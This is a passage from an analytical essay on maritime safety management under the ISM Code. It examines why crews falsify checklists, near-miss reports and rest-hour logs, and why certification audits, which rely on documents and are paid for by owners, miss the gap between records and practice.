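Britain's chief inspector of marine accidents nevertheless defends thorough documentation. In *Maritime Safety Week 2026*, Loder (2026) calls a comprehensive SMS one of the most powerful tools available to mariners, and writes that systems have often failed to prevent accidents because they had not identified all the hazards. He also describes companies that treated the SMS as a compliance exercise and filed it away. His main example is a death on the cargo vessel *Laureline* in the English port of Purfleet, where a reversing trailer crushed a seaman against the ship's structure. The management company had recently introduced a procedure for work on the vehicle deck that included a danger zone around moving trailers, but the deck crew did not understand it well and routinely walked into the zone. Because the procedure already covered the hazard, more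 documentation of it would probably have made no difference.

A long manual can also contain too little. In August 2026 the Cayman Registry (2026), which registers ships under the Cayman Islands flag, issued guidance because companies were submitting systems full of "vague, aspirational, mirrored statements" instead of clear processes. "Mirrored" presumably means repeating the Code's wording. A company could address this complaint by replacing ten pages of such statements with one page of instructions, or by adding that page to the existing ten.

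Seafarers do not reject written procedures altogether. *Procedure Negligence in Coastal Cargo* (Nævestad, Størkersen and Phillips, 2018) reports a survey of coastal cargo crews in which 69% disagreed with the statement that they never used written procedures in their work on board. Using one procedure a year would be enough to disagree, but the result fits what many of the critics say, which is mostly that they want shorter procedures that suit their own ship.

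### The life of one checklist

The following history is hypothetical, but each step corresponds to a pressure described above.

A small cargo ship nearly hits a quay because its engine will not go into reverse. Afterwards the master writes eight steps on a card, including testing the engine in reverse, testing the steering and making the anchors ready, and hangs it by the wheel. Before each arrival, the officer on watch spends ten minutes reading and carrying out each step in turn, without having to sign anything.

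In the second year an internal auditor notices that the ship has no record of anyone using the card. The company turns the card into a form with boxes, times and a signature. This is reasonable because the office can now see whether a ship is skipping the tests.

The company then starts adding lines to the form. It adds three after a pilot complains about the boarding ladder, six after a man on another of its ships hurts his hand while mooring, and eight because a customer wants questions about the cargo answered before arrival. Later it buys a ready-made manual with its own 20-line arrival form, and it keeps both forms because nobody is sure which one the auditor will want to see. The crew now has 45 lines to complete. At the original pace, this would take 56 minutes, during the hour when the officer is also navigating, watching traffic and talking to the port.

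The officer therefore tests the eight things that matter and fills in the rest after the ship has moored. Leaving the boxes blank would be more honest, but it would get the ship into trouble. The Master Mariner, a website for officers preparing for exams, gives as its example of a non-conformity pre-arrival checklists that are repeatedly left incomplete for lack of time. Ticking a box an hour late causes no such trouble, and on most days the answer would have been the same if the officer had done the check.

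Eventually a new officer joins who never saw the card, and nothing on the form distinguishes the master's eight lines from the 37 added later. The officer starts conscientiously at the top and runs out of time before reaching the astern test, which is now on line 31.

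## How records come apart from what crews do

Officers sometimes fill in forms after the event. In *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, Bhattacharya (2012) draws on the diary he kept on board. On one tanker, he recorded that the second officer, while on watch, completed the planning forms for a passage the ship had already finished. On all four of his research voyages, officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists. They completed some late and falsified others.

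Bhattacharya found the same habits, such as completing forms late, on every ship he sailed on, so he looked for the cause in how the companies managed and employed their crews rather than in the carelessness of individual officers.

### Two well-regarded tanker companies

Between 2006 and 2009 Bhattacharya studied two companies that ran tankers from offices in Europe. He read their manuals and correspondence and interviewed 20 managers. He also sailed on two ships from each company, for 49 days in all, and interviewed 67 seafarers for about an hour and a half each. Port authorities detained the companies' ships much less often than the industry average, major oil companies trusted them with cargo, and their ISM certificates were in order. His doctoral thesis on this fieldwork, *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health* (2009), focuses on risk assessment, incident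 reporting and audits, and compares how managers and crews viewed each.

Managers thought the office had already largely dealt with the risks. The office had drawn on regulations and industry guides to write procedures and checklists, and the crew's job was to follow them. When accidents happened, managers blamed seafarers for not following the procedures. They wanted strict compliance because they could not see what went on aboard, and because the whole crew changed every few months, so the people on a ship often knew little of its history.

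All the seafarers dismissed the SMS. They regarded the checklists as reminders at best, and said they judged risks from experience. A chief officer complained that the SMS listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone knew, but did not explain what to do when something went wrong, as it did every day. The crews did not object to written instructions as such. Engineers on one ship relied on a manual that they updated themselves, with pipe diagrams, step-by-step instructions and the hazards that earlier crews had met. The manual predated the current managers' contract to run the ship.

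In audits, the companies treated completed paperwork as proof of safe work. One company's auditor, who was also its safety manager, told Bhattacharya that "checking documentation is in fact the only thing I do". An officer needed a full set of forms to satisfy this auditor, and could fill them out in the evening.

Incident reporting suffered from a different problem, fear of blame, which was the most common finding on all four ships. Both companies had a written policy of not blaming people who reported incidents. But their report forms included questions such as whether the crew had ignored regulations to finish the job, and the suggested root causes included "lack of ability". One of the designated persons ashore said it would be too idealistic never to identify who was at fault. A chief officer said that the crew reported only injuries and damage to the ship or the jetty, because anything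 else would give the office ammunition.

Bhattacharya attributes all this to insecure jobs, low trust and the crews' lack of any real part in managing safety. Seafarers on contracts of a few months depend on managers for the next one. They might lose it by objecting to a useless checklist, which takes only a few minutes to tick. Ratings, the crew members below officer rank, were the most exposed to this risk. Managers wondered whether ratings kept quiet in safety meetings because of poor English or low motivation. One rating explained that talking too much might show up in his appraisal, and that he had a wife and two children at university. Crews also had hardly any union presence through which to complain together. Managers therefore rarely heard which procedures were useless. They saw late and sloppy forms, took these as a sign of apathy, and responded with more checks, which made the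 crews trust them less.

This explanation is convincing, but Bhattacharya studied only two companies, and short contracts were the norm across the industry, so he could not show that crews in secure jobs would have behaved differently. He also calls the Code a failure in these companies because it did not work as intended, but this does not mean that the ships were dangerous. Their safety records were at least as good as their companies' averages. Crews worked carefully by their own methods and treated the forms as a separate, unrelated task.

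### Reports that managers did not want

Xue, Tang and Walters provide part of the missing comparison in *Decoupled implementation?*. They interviewed 14 managers and 55 seafarers at two Chinese companies that ran chemical tankers, and one of the researchers sailed on four voyages. In the first company, most of the crew had contracts of five to ten years. In the second, only about 15% had long contracts, usually of three or five years. If short contracts were the main reason crews didn't report problems, the first company's crews should have reported them much more freely.

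Xue and colleagues describe much the same reluctance to report problems in both companies. Officers in the first company had secure jobs, so they worried less about being rehired and more about promotion. To be promoted, an officer needed managers to arrange the licence examination and then make the appointment, and managers counted reported problems against candidates. Insecure jobs probably make concealment worse, but managers in both companies controlled the crew's career prospects and took reports as a sign of incompetence.

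The managers all said they encouraged reporting, and the first company paid 200 yuan for each report of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Yet one manager also said, "Generally if they do not report any problem, it is good news." Crews learned to believe the second message. When one ship reported that a lifeboat engine would not start by hand, a superintendent (a shore manager who looks after particular ships) asked the captain to check more thoroughly before reporting such things. An engineer who reported a fault that was expensive to fix could expect to be asked whether the company should scrap the ship.

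Safety bonuses also discouraged crews from reporting accidents. In the second company the bonus made up 10% of a seafarer's pay, and in both companies an accident could reduce it for everyone on board. On one voyage a roller tore off a motorman's thumbnail. The crew did not report it, because they expected managers to blame a breach of procedure and cut the whole ship's bonus. The second engineer said the real cause was fatigue. A manager who read that ship's records would have found no injury and no sign that the crew was tired.

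Some records also described events that had not happened. The second company required each of its 15 tankers to report at least two near misses a month, and its rules said that ships should not repeat a case another ship had reported. Full compliance would have meant 360 different near misses a year. Deck officers admitted making up near misses when they had none to report. Others reported harmless faults, such as flour left on a fire station in the galley. Crews needed a few such reports because outside inspectors expected to see some. When the first company once told a ship to hide all its deficiency reports before an inspection, the inspector recorded their absence as a deficiency.

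### Where fear was not the main reason

In Finland the atmosphere was less threatening, but crews still reported very little. *Finnish Maritime Personnel's Conceptions on Safety Management and Safety Culture* (Lappalainen, 2016) drew on observations of audits and interviews with 94 people, including crew members, managers and government inspectors. Seven shipping companies took part. Some ships produced only one to three incident reports a year, and others 20 to 30. Crews admitted to auditors without embarrassment that they seldom wrote reports. Some inspectors said that people did not lack the courage to report and talked openly about near misses on board, but saw no point in writing them down if nothing had broken.

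Masters complained of a clumsy electronic system, and one deck officer thought reports disappeared into a black hole. A busy officer will sensibly stop sending reports if the office never replies. Blame also played some part. Inspectors also said that people disliked reporting their own mistakes, and nearly all the reports concerned technical faults. One master described a power failure that had been reported as technical, although the real cause was that the engine ratings were exhausted.

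The most recent evidence is an Indonesian study, *Implementation of International Safety Management (ISM) Code For Enhancing Maritime Safety* (Pribadi, Rahayu and colleagues, 2026), which combined a survey of 186 seafarers on merchant ships using the port of Surabaya with interviews and observation of work on board. In the survey, 95% gave positive answers about compliance with safety procedures, yet 11% to 15% said that operational pressure had sometimes led to shortcuts, so some respondents must have said both. The high scores are weak evidence of how often crews follow procedures, because shipping companies helped with the data collection, the researchers chose participants deliberately instead of at random, and they did not test the questionnaire's reliability. The interviews are more useful. Senior officers or shore staff usually revised procedures without asking the people who carried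 them out, and some crew members thought the documents were there for the auditor.

All four studies found crews with little say over procedures or little reason to report honestly. Their findings differ more on how much of the system is worth having. Most of the Finns considered safety management beneficial, even essential, and criticized how companies applied it. Some Finnish masters welcomed outside audits because outsiders notice things the crew has stopped seeing. Seafarers in Surabaya valued safety meetings and discussing hazards before a job. Even on the ships Bhattacharya studied, an engineer conceded that the SMS could help with a task he rarely did. Crews can therefore value parts of a safety system while falsifying some of its records.

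### A rest log that cannot be true

Hours-of-rest records show most clearly how honest people end up writing false records. International rules on seafarers' training and working conditions require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. Seafarers may split the daily rest into at most two periods, one of at least six hours. These rules still permit a 91-hour working week, and governments can allow 98 hours for up to two weeks at a time.

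On a small cargo ship with only two officers to keep watch, the master and the mate alternate, six hours on and six hours off. On paper this is legal, with 12 hours of rest a day in two blocks of six. But it leaves no time for other work, and the officers have a lot of other work in port. The following day is an invented example.

| Time | What the mate did | What the mate logged |
| --- | --- | --- |
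| 00:00–06:00 | Kept watch | Work |
| 06:00–08:00 | Rested | Rest |
| 08:00–09:00 | Helped to moor the ship | Rest |
| 09:00–12:00 | Rested | Rest |
| 12:00–18:00 | Supervised cargo | Work |
| 18:00–19:00 | Planned the next passage | Rest |
| 19:00–24:00 | Rested | Rest |

The mate rested for exactly 10 hours, the daily minimum. But the rest was split into three periods when the rules allow two, and the longest was five hours when one must be at least six. Seven such days would give 70 hours of rest, seven short of the weekly minimum. The exceptions would not help, because they also require one six-hour period. The mate logs two hours of work as rest, so the record shows 12 hours of rest in two legal periods.

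If the mate refused to moor the ship or plan the passage, somebody else would have to do it, and the master is on the same rota. A third watchkeeper would solve most of the problem by cutting each officer's watches to eight hours a day, which would give the mate 14 hours off even with the same two extra tasks.

Some companies tell crews to work seven hours on and five off instead. Officers work the same number of hours as before, but each gets one seven-hour rest, so an extra hour of work no longer has to break the six-hour rule.

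Some seafarers describe pressure to keep records that don't match their work. *A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), a World Maritime University study, quotes a second officer who had no trouble with the rules on rest while at sea. In port, he stood six-hour cargo watches and then had to plan the route before sailing, and he logged the planning as rest to avoid showing a violation. A captain with a crew of five said he could not both maintain the ship and keep a lookout on the bridge, but he risked trouble with port inspectors if the records did not show a lookout.

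The flag State approves each ship's minimum crew. One participant in the study pointed out that this crew is enough to sail the ship from one port to another, but does not allow for the work to be done on arrival. A firm that manages a ship may have to persuade the owner to pay for a larger crew.

### How seafarers adjust the log, and how many do

Most ships now keep the log on a computer, and the program typically marks a violation in red. Its designers presumably wanted officers to notice tired colleagues, but it also shows them which entries to change. Some programs, according to people Baumler and colleagues interviewed, will not let the user save a record that breaks the rules. Crew members often don't write their own entries at all. A chief engineer who had recorded his true hours after an emergency found that the master had changed them at the end of the month. One captain described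 keeping two records, one of rest hours for official purposes and another of overtime for pay, which had to be accurate. (Inspectors can exploit such differences by cross-checking.)

For the 2020 study, Baumler and colleagues held two group discussions and interviewed 81 people in 71 interviews, including port inspectors, company representatives and 20 seafarers. A serving ship's master interviewed the seafarers, which may have helped them speak freely. All 20 had adjusted records or seen others do it, and 17 blamed crews that were too small. *Ship first* (2020), an article that appears to use the same interviews, identifies fear of what inspectors might find as the main motive. Twenty people are too few to show how common the practice is across the industry.

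Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that in the follow-up, *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*. They ran an online survey in six languages in the second half of 2022 and kept 6,304 valid responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities. They asked about "adjustment" because the harsher words used in earlier surveys might have put people off. Of the 4,777 who answered that question, 64.3% said they sometimes adjusted their records after exceeding the limits and 31.6% said they did not. Most of the remaining 4.1% explained that someone else, such as a superior, did it for them.

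The share who adjusted their records is probably higher among people who exceeded the limits. In answer to another question, 11.7% said they never exceeded them, and so had nothing to adjust. If all of them answered "no" when asked about adjusting records, about 73% of the rest adjusted theirs.

The sample was not random. Fifty-one organisations advertised the survey, tired and angry seafarers may have been keener to answer, and about three-quarters of respondents were officers. A charity linked to the international transport unions funded the work. The unions have an interest in larger crews, though the researchers say the charity did not interfere. But people would not normally claim to have falsified a log if they hadn't, and earlier surveys also suggest that many seafarers under-record their hours. Bhatia and colleagues cite two of these. In a survey of British seafarers, published in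 2005 and 2006, 37.3% said they never under-recorded their hours. In a 2016 survey of 340 Latvian junior officers, 31% said they recorded all their overtime.

Those figures are good evidence of paperwork compliance but poor evidence that records have drifted away from practice over time. The three surveys asked different groups different questions, so they cannot establish a trend, and the share of honest record-keepers looks much the same in all of them. Rest logs may have been unreliable from the start. There is also little sign that actual working hours have improved. Marine Link (2026) reports that a newer World Maritime University survey of 4,372 seafarers again found persistently long working hours and limited rest.

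### When the target is zero

In the 2022 survey, 80.2% of respondents agreed that people adjusted rest records to avoid findings at inspections, and 75.0% agreed that they did it to avoid problems with the company. Only 31.1% agreed that they did it for financial benefit.

How companies react to honest logs explains much of this. About half the respondents said they reported violations to the company. Two-thirds said the company then questioned how the ship was being managed, and 49.1% said it told the ship to adjust the record. Only 22.4% said it provided more crew. These are the seafarers' accounts, and managers might well give different ones. A company representative in the 2020 study said that crews could get additional colleagues only by recording their hours correctly, because otherwise there was no proof that they needed them.

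Targets make this worse. Some companies judge masters by the number of non-conformities on their ships, and the ideal number is zero. Survey respondents broke the rest-hour rules 7.1 times a month on average. On a ship with 20 people, that would be about 142 violations a month. If the ship has too few people, the master cannot eliminate these violations by better planning, but can edit the records in an afternoon to show none.

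Suppose ten ships in a fleet each have 100 rest-hour violations a month, and nine of the masters report none. The tenth master, who reports all 100, appears to run the only ship with a problem. If the company uses these figures to award bonuses or choose masters for the next contract, it will tend to reward the other nine. A shipowners' representative told Baumler and colleagues that companies that tie a performance target directly to rest-hour violations are building a system for people to misdeclare what they have done.

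The same target gives masters a reason to resist an auditor's findings. A master who accepts a non-conformity will have to explain it to the office, and one seafarer said that a deficiency damages a reputation built over years. It is safer for the master to argue that the finding is only an observation, to fix the fault before anyone records it, or to make sure beforehand that the records contain nothing to find. However, a representative of a non-governmental organisation knew of captains who received bonuses for having no non-conformities, but had never heard of this leading a captain to pressure the crew over rest hours.

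### Matching the remedy to the cause

The managers in Bhattacharya's study blamed careless crews, so they used training and closer checks. One company had senior officers watch their juniors at work and send notes on their behaviour to the office. Training and checks would help if seafarers did not know the procedures or could not be bothered to follow them, but they do little about the causes the crews described, which need different remedies.

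Some procedures do not fit the job, such as the chief officer's tank-cleaning checklist, which covered what everyone knew but left out what went wrong. The people who do the work should help rewrite such procedures, as the engineers had done with their manual. The Finnish reporting systems have a similar fault, because the forms take effort and filing them seems to change nothing. A shorter form and a prompt reply from the office might be enough to fix this.

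In other cases the procedure is reasonable, but the ship has too few people or hours to follow it. The requirement in the rest rules for one unbroken rest of six hours is an example. Shortening the rest log would not give the mate more sleep. For that, the company has to add crew, move work ashore, or allow more time in port.

The third cause is punishment for honest reports. The injured motorman's crew knew how to report the accident and had time to do it, but expected to lose money if they did. To change that, the company would have had to stop cutting bonuses over reported accidents and stop treating a long list of problems as a sign of a bad ship. A better form or a bigger crew would not have changed it. Longer contracts would probably help too, but the Chinese companies show that they are not enough if managers still hold reports against people who want promotion.

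A ship can have all three problems at once, and solving one may expose another. If a company promised never to punish crew for honest rest logs, the logs would probably become more accurate within weeks and show how often the crew was breaking the law. The company would then have to pay for more crew or go back to discouraging honest logs. Electronic time records that nobody can edit would force the same choice without settling it. When Bhatia and colleagues asked seafarers to rank long-term measures against fatigue, the seafarers put realistic crew sizes and better limits on working time ahead of tamper-proof records.

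## Why certification audits miss the gap

Outside auditors had passed both tanker companies Bhattacharya studied, although officers on their ships falsified some forms. An auditor who can't tell a false record from a true one can still question the crew, ask for a drill or walk round the ship. But companies and auditors arrange audits in a way that leaves little opportunity for these checks.

Few people have studied ISM audits. *Ensuring the Quality of ISM Audits* (2023) describes even their legal framework as sparsely researched. The closest look at the audits themselves is Batalden and Sydnes (2015), *Auditing in the Maritime Industry*, which draws on 18 interviews and focuses on offshore supply vessels. IMO's 2024 study adds the views of people who order, carry out and undergo audits. The evidence on how auditors work therefore comes mostly from what people in the industry say, and hardly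 any of it comes from observing a sample of audits.

### An audit from notice to close-out

The invented cargo ship's arrival checklist grew to 45 lines. The officer runs out of time before testing the engine in reverse, then ticks the remaining boxes after the ship has moored. The ship is now due for its certification audit. The audit below is also invented, but people in the industry described each of its weaknesses to Batalden and Sydnes or to IMO.

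The company knows the audit date in advance, so it has time to prepare. One seafarer told IMO that managers ashore panic about fixing problems in the weeks before an audit, and that months of safety meetings are "reviewed within minutes of each other". Some preparation improves safety, since a fire door that the crew repairs for the auditor will also work in a fire, but preparing the records does not. On the cargo ship, for example, the master notices that four arrival checklists are missing and asks the officer to complete them.

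Auditors board ships in port. Batalden and Sydnes found that this limits how well auditors can judge whether a crew follows its SMS, because most of the operations the SMS covers are not happening then. The auditor will not see anyone use the arrival checklist, because the ship has already arrived, or see who keeps a lookout at night. Sailing with the ship would solve this, but it could take days.

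People in several of the groups IMO interviewed also thought auditors spent too little time on board, and some said that auditors often check other things on the same visit, such as the ship's security and the crew's working conditions. One flag State official had heard from an auditor that there was not even time to collect all the documents. Since the pandemic, some auditors have audited ships remotely, and most groups wanted them to stop. A remote auditor sees only the documents the company sends and what the person holding the camera chooses to show.

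An auditor with a few hours in port will mostly read documents. Batalden and Sydnes found that auditors assessed compliance mainly by inspecting documents, and that some companies adjusted their safety management systems to suit the audit rather than to make them effective. They also found that some auditors lacked the operational knowledge to judge what they were reading. On the cargo ship, the auditor picks ten arrival checklists and finds every box ticked. An auditor who had brought a ship into port might wonder how one officer completed 45 checks while also navigating.

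Watching a drill would at least let the auditor see the crew at work, but no international rule requires it, according to a recognised organisation that answered IMO's questions. Some flag States require it, but many don't, and neither does IACS, the association of classification societies. The recognised organisation added that lack of time can make even a witnessed drill less useful.

The auditor does find one fault, a missing signature on a maintenance record, and reports a minor non-conformity, which the company must show it has corrected. Some groups told IMO that recognised organisations accept poor or limited evidence of such corrections. Here, the office sends a signed copy of the record and a reminder to the fleet, and the auditor closes the finding. The ship keeps its certificate without anyone having asked the officer when the crew last tested the engine in reverse.

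The company's own auditors should be able to find what an outside auditor misses, because they can visit more often and know the ships. But most of the groups IMO interviewed said internal audits were poor, and that some internal auditors did not go aboard either. A port inspector described reading a perfect internal audit report on a ship in bad enough condition to detain.

Half the groups nevertheless considered ISM certification effective and said audits were generally useful. This is consistent with the complaints. An auditor reading documents in port can find a missing procedure, an overdue repair or an unqualified officer, all of which are worth finding, but is much less likely to notice that a completed checklist records checks nobody did.

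### More records or better evidence

One remedy is for auditors to read more records. How much this helps depends on how often a false record can be recognized as false by reading it.

Suppose a share *f* of the records is false, and an auditor who reads a false record notices with probability *d*. Each record the auditor reads then has a probability *fd* of being false and recognised as false. The probability of catching no false records in *n* records is (1 − *fd*)^*n*, so the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

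If half the records are false, the results are as follows.

| Chance of noticing that a false record is false | Auditor reads 10 records | Auditor reads 20 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% |

The 2% row is probably closer to the result of an auditor reading well-kept checklists one at a time. A tick made an hour late looks like any other tick, and the mate's false rest log showed two neat six-hour rests. Doubling the sample raises the chance of catching a false record only from 10% to 18%. The auditor would have to read 161 records to reach 80%, which is hardly possible in an afternoon that must also cover security and working conditions.

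An auditor who could raise the chance of noticing from 2% to 30% would get the same result from ten records. To do this, the auditor could compare each record with evidence the officer did not write for the audit. For example, if the engine's computer logs every movement, the auditor can check whether the engine ran in reverse before each arrival for which the officer ticked that box. The auditor could also ask the officer to show how the test works and how long it takes.

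The formula assumes that the auditor judges each record separately, which makes the auditor's task look harder than it sometimes is. When someone fills in many records at once, the batch may look suspicious even if each record looks fine. The seafarer who described months of meeting reviews completed within minutes had seen this pattern, and an auditor could find it by sorting the files by when they were last changed.

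In other ways the formula overstates how well the audit works. Drift starts small, and if only a tenth of the records are false, even an auditor with a 30% chance of noticing each false one has a 26% chance of catching any in a sample of ten. Catching one may also achieve little, because unless the auditor asks how many others are false, the report will list one bad form, probably as a minor non-conformity.

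Growing paperwork makes sampling harder. *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion* (2018), a study of Norwegian coastal transport, notes that most research describes safety management systems as complicated for crews to use and for auditors and regulators to control. If a company doubles its forms and the auditor's time stays the same, the share of forms the auditor reads falls by half.

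### What auditors might have found before 65 accidents

IMO's experts tried to find out whether better inspections could have revealed the faults behind accidents. They first checked whether each of their 65 accident reports identified the safety management system (SMS) as a contributing factor. Fifty-three did, which is not surprising because the reports were chosen for mentioning safety management.

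The second question was whether the analyst thought the fault could have been identified during an inspection before the accident. The answer was yes in 37 cases and maybe or probably in 13, a total of 50 out of 65 (77%). IMO cites this as further evidence that auditors miss violations of the Code during certification.

The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The analysts already knew which fault had mattered, while an auditor would have had to inspect a whole ship without knowing that. The analysts also asked whether an inspector could have found the fault, which is a much easier standard to meet than whether a competent inspector normally would have. And the published verdicts do not record when auditors were last aboard, so some of the faults may have developed since then.

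The verdicts also varied by analyst, as the experts acknowledged they might. The study's annex lists one of two analysts against each report. A count of the annex shows that the first answered yes or maybe in 29 of 33 cases and the second in 22 of 32. (The total of 51 is one more than the IMO's figure, because some answers are hard to classify.) The first analyst may have reviewed accidents with more obvious causes. But the annex gives no second opinion on any report, so we can't check how often the two would have agreed.

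The individual cases are more informative than the total, because the analysts often noted how an inspector could have found the fault. On one ship, officers recorded every day that they were using the bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. Against company rules, the key was always left in the alarm, so anyone could switch it off. The investigators thought the log entries were a "paper exercise". The analyst noted that an auditor could have checked where the key was and asked the officers about it.

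In another case, some of the crew said not all drills had taken place as they should have, although the records showed them as done. When the ship caught fire, the crew did not follow the procedure for releasing carbon dioxide to put it out. The analyst thought an inspector could have found the problem by asking for a fire drill.

On a cement carrier, a rope dragged a seaman into a winch and he later died. His training checklist referred him to a set of books, about 500 pages long, on merchant ships in general, and someone had signed the checklist as complete on the day he came aboard. An auditor looking only for missing entries would have passed it, although comparing the date with the length of the books would have shown that it could not be true.

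According to IMO, a car carrier that ran aground had a safety management system in good order, but the study reports that it "was not used in practice". The watch alarm was off, the voyage recorder was broken and the chief officer was alone on the bridge. The master knew about several of these breaches. An auditor could have found the broken recorder in port, but would probably have needed a frank conversation with the crew to learn about the rest.

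Some faults were visible in the documents themselves. One ship had no instructions for preventing typhoon damage, and another used nearly identical risk assessments for every job. Anyone who read those documents with the ship's work in mind could have noticed. If auditors did read them, they probably missed the faults because they lacked time or knowledge, not because the crew hid anything.

Some faults would probably have escaped any audit. After one collision, an officer failed to call the master as the SMS required, and the analyst thought no inspector could have foreseen that. In another collision, neither ship kept a proper lookout. This seemed to be normal on both ships, but their ISM audits had not found it. The analyst thought an auditor could have learned of it only by interviewing the crew.

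### From 9% to 50%

If auditors all worked to the same standard, they should find problems at roughly similar rates on similar ships. IMO obtained results for 2019 to 2023 from several recognised organisations, which it identifies only by letter, and from one flag State. The last column below is calculated from the totals in the study.

| | Office audits with a non-conformity | Ship audits with a non-conformity | Non-conformities per 100 ship audits |
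| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation A | 9.1% | 9.2% | 19 |
| Organisation B | 50.1% | 45.8% | 93 |
| Organisation C | 19.2% | 22.5% | 31 |
| Organisation D | 21.4% | 20.3% | 54 |
| Organisation F | 26.1% | 24.2% | not available |
| One flag State, using eight organisations | 30.2% | 25.1% | 48 |

A carried out 18,800 ship audits and B 7,715, too many for chance to explain the difference between their percentages. Leniency is an obvious explanation, but there are at least three others.

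A's customers may run better ships. The mix of companies, ship types and ship ages differs between recognised organisations, and a fleet of new tankers should produce fewer findings than a fleet of old general cargo ships.

Organisation A may also find the same faults but classify them differently. Auditors can record a weakness as an observation, which is less serious than a non-conformity, and IMO left observations out of its count. Recording habits might also explain why organisations C and D differ. They found non-conformities on almost the same share of ships, but when they found any, D listed 2.7 on average and C listed 1.4. D's auditors may have divided one fault into several findings, or D's ships may have had more faults.

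The data may not be comparable. The organisations supplied them in different formats and levels of detail, with some inconsistencies. The experts had to recode a lot of them and warned that systematic comparison was difficult. The period also includes the pandemic, when some organisations may have relied more than others on remote audits.

The table shows that each organisation found problems at nearly the same rate in offices as on ships, although office and ship audits examine quite different things. This suggests that the differences between organisations come from their general practice or their choice of customers rather than from, say, a few strict ship auditors.

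To separate leniency from the other explanations, researchers would have to compare audits of similar ships, or check whether ships that A passed did worse in later port inspections than ships that B passed. IMO's experts could not do this because most of the data lacked the numbers that identify individual ships. The spread is a good reason to suspect that a certificate's meaning depends on who issued it, but it doesn't prove that A is lax or B is thorough.

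Flag State officials have a similar suspicion about serious findings. One told IMO, "I have yet to see an RO [recognised organisation] raising a major [non-conformity]". The five ROs that supplied the figures did report major non-conformities, 1,499 on ships and 150 in offices over the five years, but these made up only 6% of all non-conformities on ships and under 3% of those in offices.

### What auditors find and what causes accidents

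Another way to look for blind spots is to compare audit findings with the causes of accidents. Batalden and Sydnes (2013), in *Maritime safety and the ISM code*, examined 85 British investigation reports published between 2002 and 2010, covering 94 cases. They identified 478 causal factors and assigned each to a section of the ISM Code. IMO sorted the audit findings by the same sections.

| Section of the ISM Code | Share of non-conformities in ship audits, 2019–2023 | Share of causal factors in British accident reports, 2002–2010 |
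| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance of the ship and equipment | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Shipboard operations | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Resources and personnel | 10.8% | 28.0% |
| Emergency preparedness | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Company verification, review and evaluation | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Master's responsibility and authority | 2.3% | 14.4% |

Maintenance is the largest category in the audits but a fairly small one in the accidents, and for personnel it is the other way round. In all the British cases the crew had the required formal qualifications, but some lacked the skill to operate the ship or its equipment safely. An auditor in port can see rust and check an officer's certificate, but can't easily see whether the officer knows how to anchor in a strong wind.

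The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different decades and fleets, and because the researchers had to judge which section each accident cause belonged to. Maintenance may be rare among the accident causes because auditors are good at finding worn equipment, which companies then repair before it causes an accident. Company verification is mainly a matter for the office, where it accounts for 13.3% of findings, much closer to its share of accident causes.

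The mismatch between seafarers' accounts and audit findings is harder to explain away when it concerns the master's authority. Seafarers told IMO that commercial pressure could override the master's final say on safety in practice, and one wrote that the master's authority was "only on paper". Yet the whole section on the master accounts for only about 2% of non-conformities, both on ships and in offices.

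Most of that 2% is not about the master's authority either, since the section also covers routine duties such as motivating the crew and reviewing the SMS. Three recognised organisations broke their findings down by paragraph. They attributed five of 15,430 non-conformities on ships to the paragraph on overriding authority, and none of those in offices. Under that paragraph, the company should state in its SMS that the master has this authority. Almost any company can copy the sentence into its manual, and the auditor can then tick it off. But the auditor can't tell from the manual whether a master who delays a sailing gets another contract.

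A low count can also mean that a problem is rare. Only seven of the 273 seafarers who suggested improvements to the Code mentioned the master's authority. But IMO's experts thought such problems were probably hard to identify in audits and inspections. The audit figures would be low in either case, so they should not reassure anyone that masters are free to say no.

### When the owner pays

Many people in the industry blame the way auditors are paid. The shipping company pays the recognised organisation that audits it, and usually pays the same organisation to survey and class the ship. If the company dislikes the result of an audit, it can take all of this business elsewhere. The organisation would lose income immediately by being strict, but it risks its reputation by being lenient only if something goes wrong and somebody traces it back to the audit.

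Nearly all the groups IMO interviewed agreed that recognised organisations risked a conflict of interest and that commercial pressure was making audits worse. A company representative said that recognised organisations and flag States almost "don't want to tell us that we are not complying", because they feared the company would move to a more lenient competitor. The representative is fairly credible, because a company has little to gain by saying that its auditors are too easy on it.

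A port inspector raised a different conflict. The classification society has often been involved in a company's SMS from the start. An auditor from the same society who calls the system bad is also criticising the colleagues who accepted it, which would be awkward even if no money changed hands.

A few groups said they had experienced no conflict of interest. One recognised organisation reported that most of its clients accept audits very well, and that some even expect the auditor to raise problems they already know about but have not raised internally. A safety manager who can't get money for repairs, for example, might well welcome a non-conformity from an outside auditor. So some paying customers want honest findings, but they are presumably not the companies whose certificates people worry about.

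Competition could also shorten audits without anyone being dishonest. If one recognised organisation thought a proper ship audit took two days, but its rivals issued certificates after one, its customers would pay more and keep their ships available for longer to get the same certificate. A recognised organisation told IMO that it could not lengthen its audits alone because others would take advantage, and it wanted IMO to set guidelines on audit length. The experts recommended considering time frames for audits, as well as having auditors observe drills and making remote audits exceptional.

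The experts also favoured having one organisation audit the SMS and another carry out the ship's other surveys. An organisation that already surveys the hull and machinery knows the ship better and can notice when the maintenance records don't match the machinery, but the experts thought the advantages of separation far outweighed this. For 20 years, one flag State has allowed companies to use separate organisations, and it considers the arrangement effective. Another flag State supported separation but pointed out that the second organisation would still want the company's business. Separation leaves the auditor's employer with less business to lose, but the company still chooses and pays that employer.

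None of this establishes how much payment affects auditors' findings. Interviews can show that people believe auditors go easy on their customers, but measuring the effect would take something like the experiment in India in which researchers changed who paid factories' pollution auditors.

### Auditors with no customer to lose

Norway's system for auditing emergency preparedness in industry provides a partial test of the payment explanation. The Norwegian Industrial Safety Organisation, a national body, audits companies under a mandate from the justice ministry. Companies fund it through an annual fee and can't switch to a more lenient auditor. If payment were the main reason auditors rely on documents, these auditors should rely on them less.

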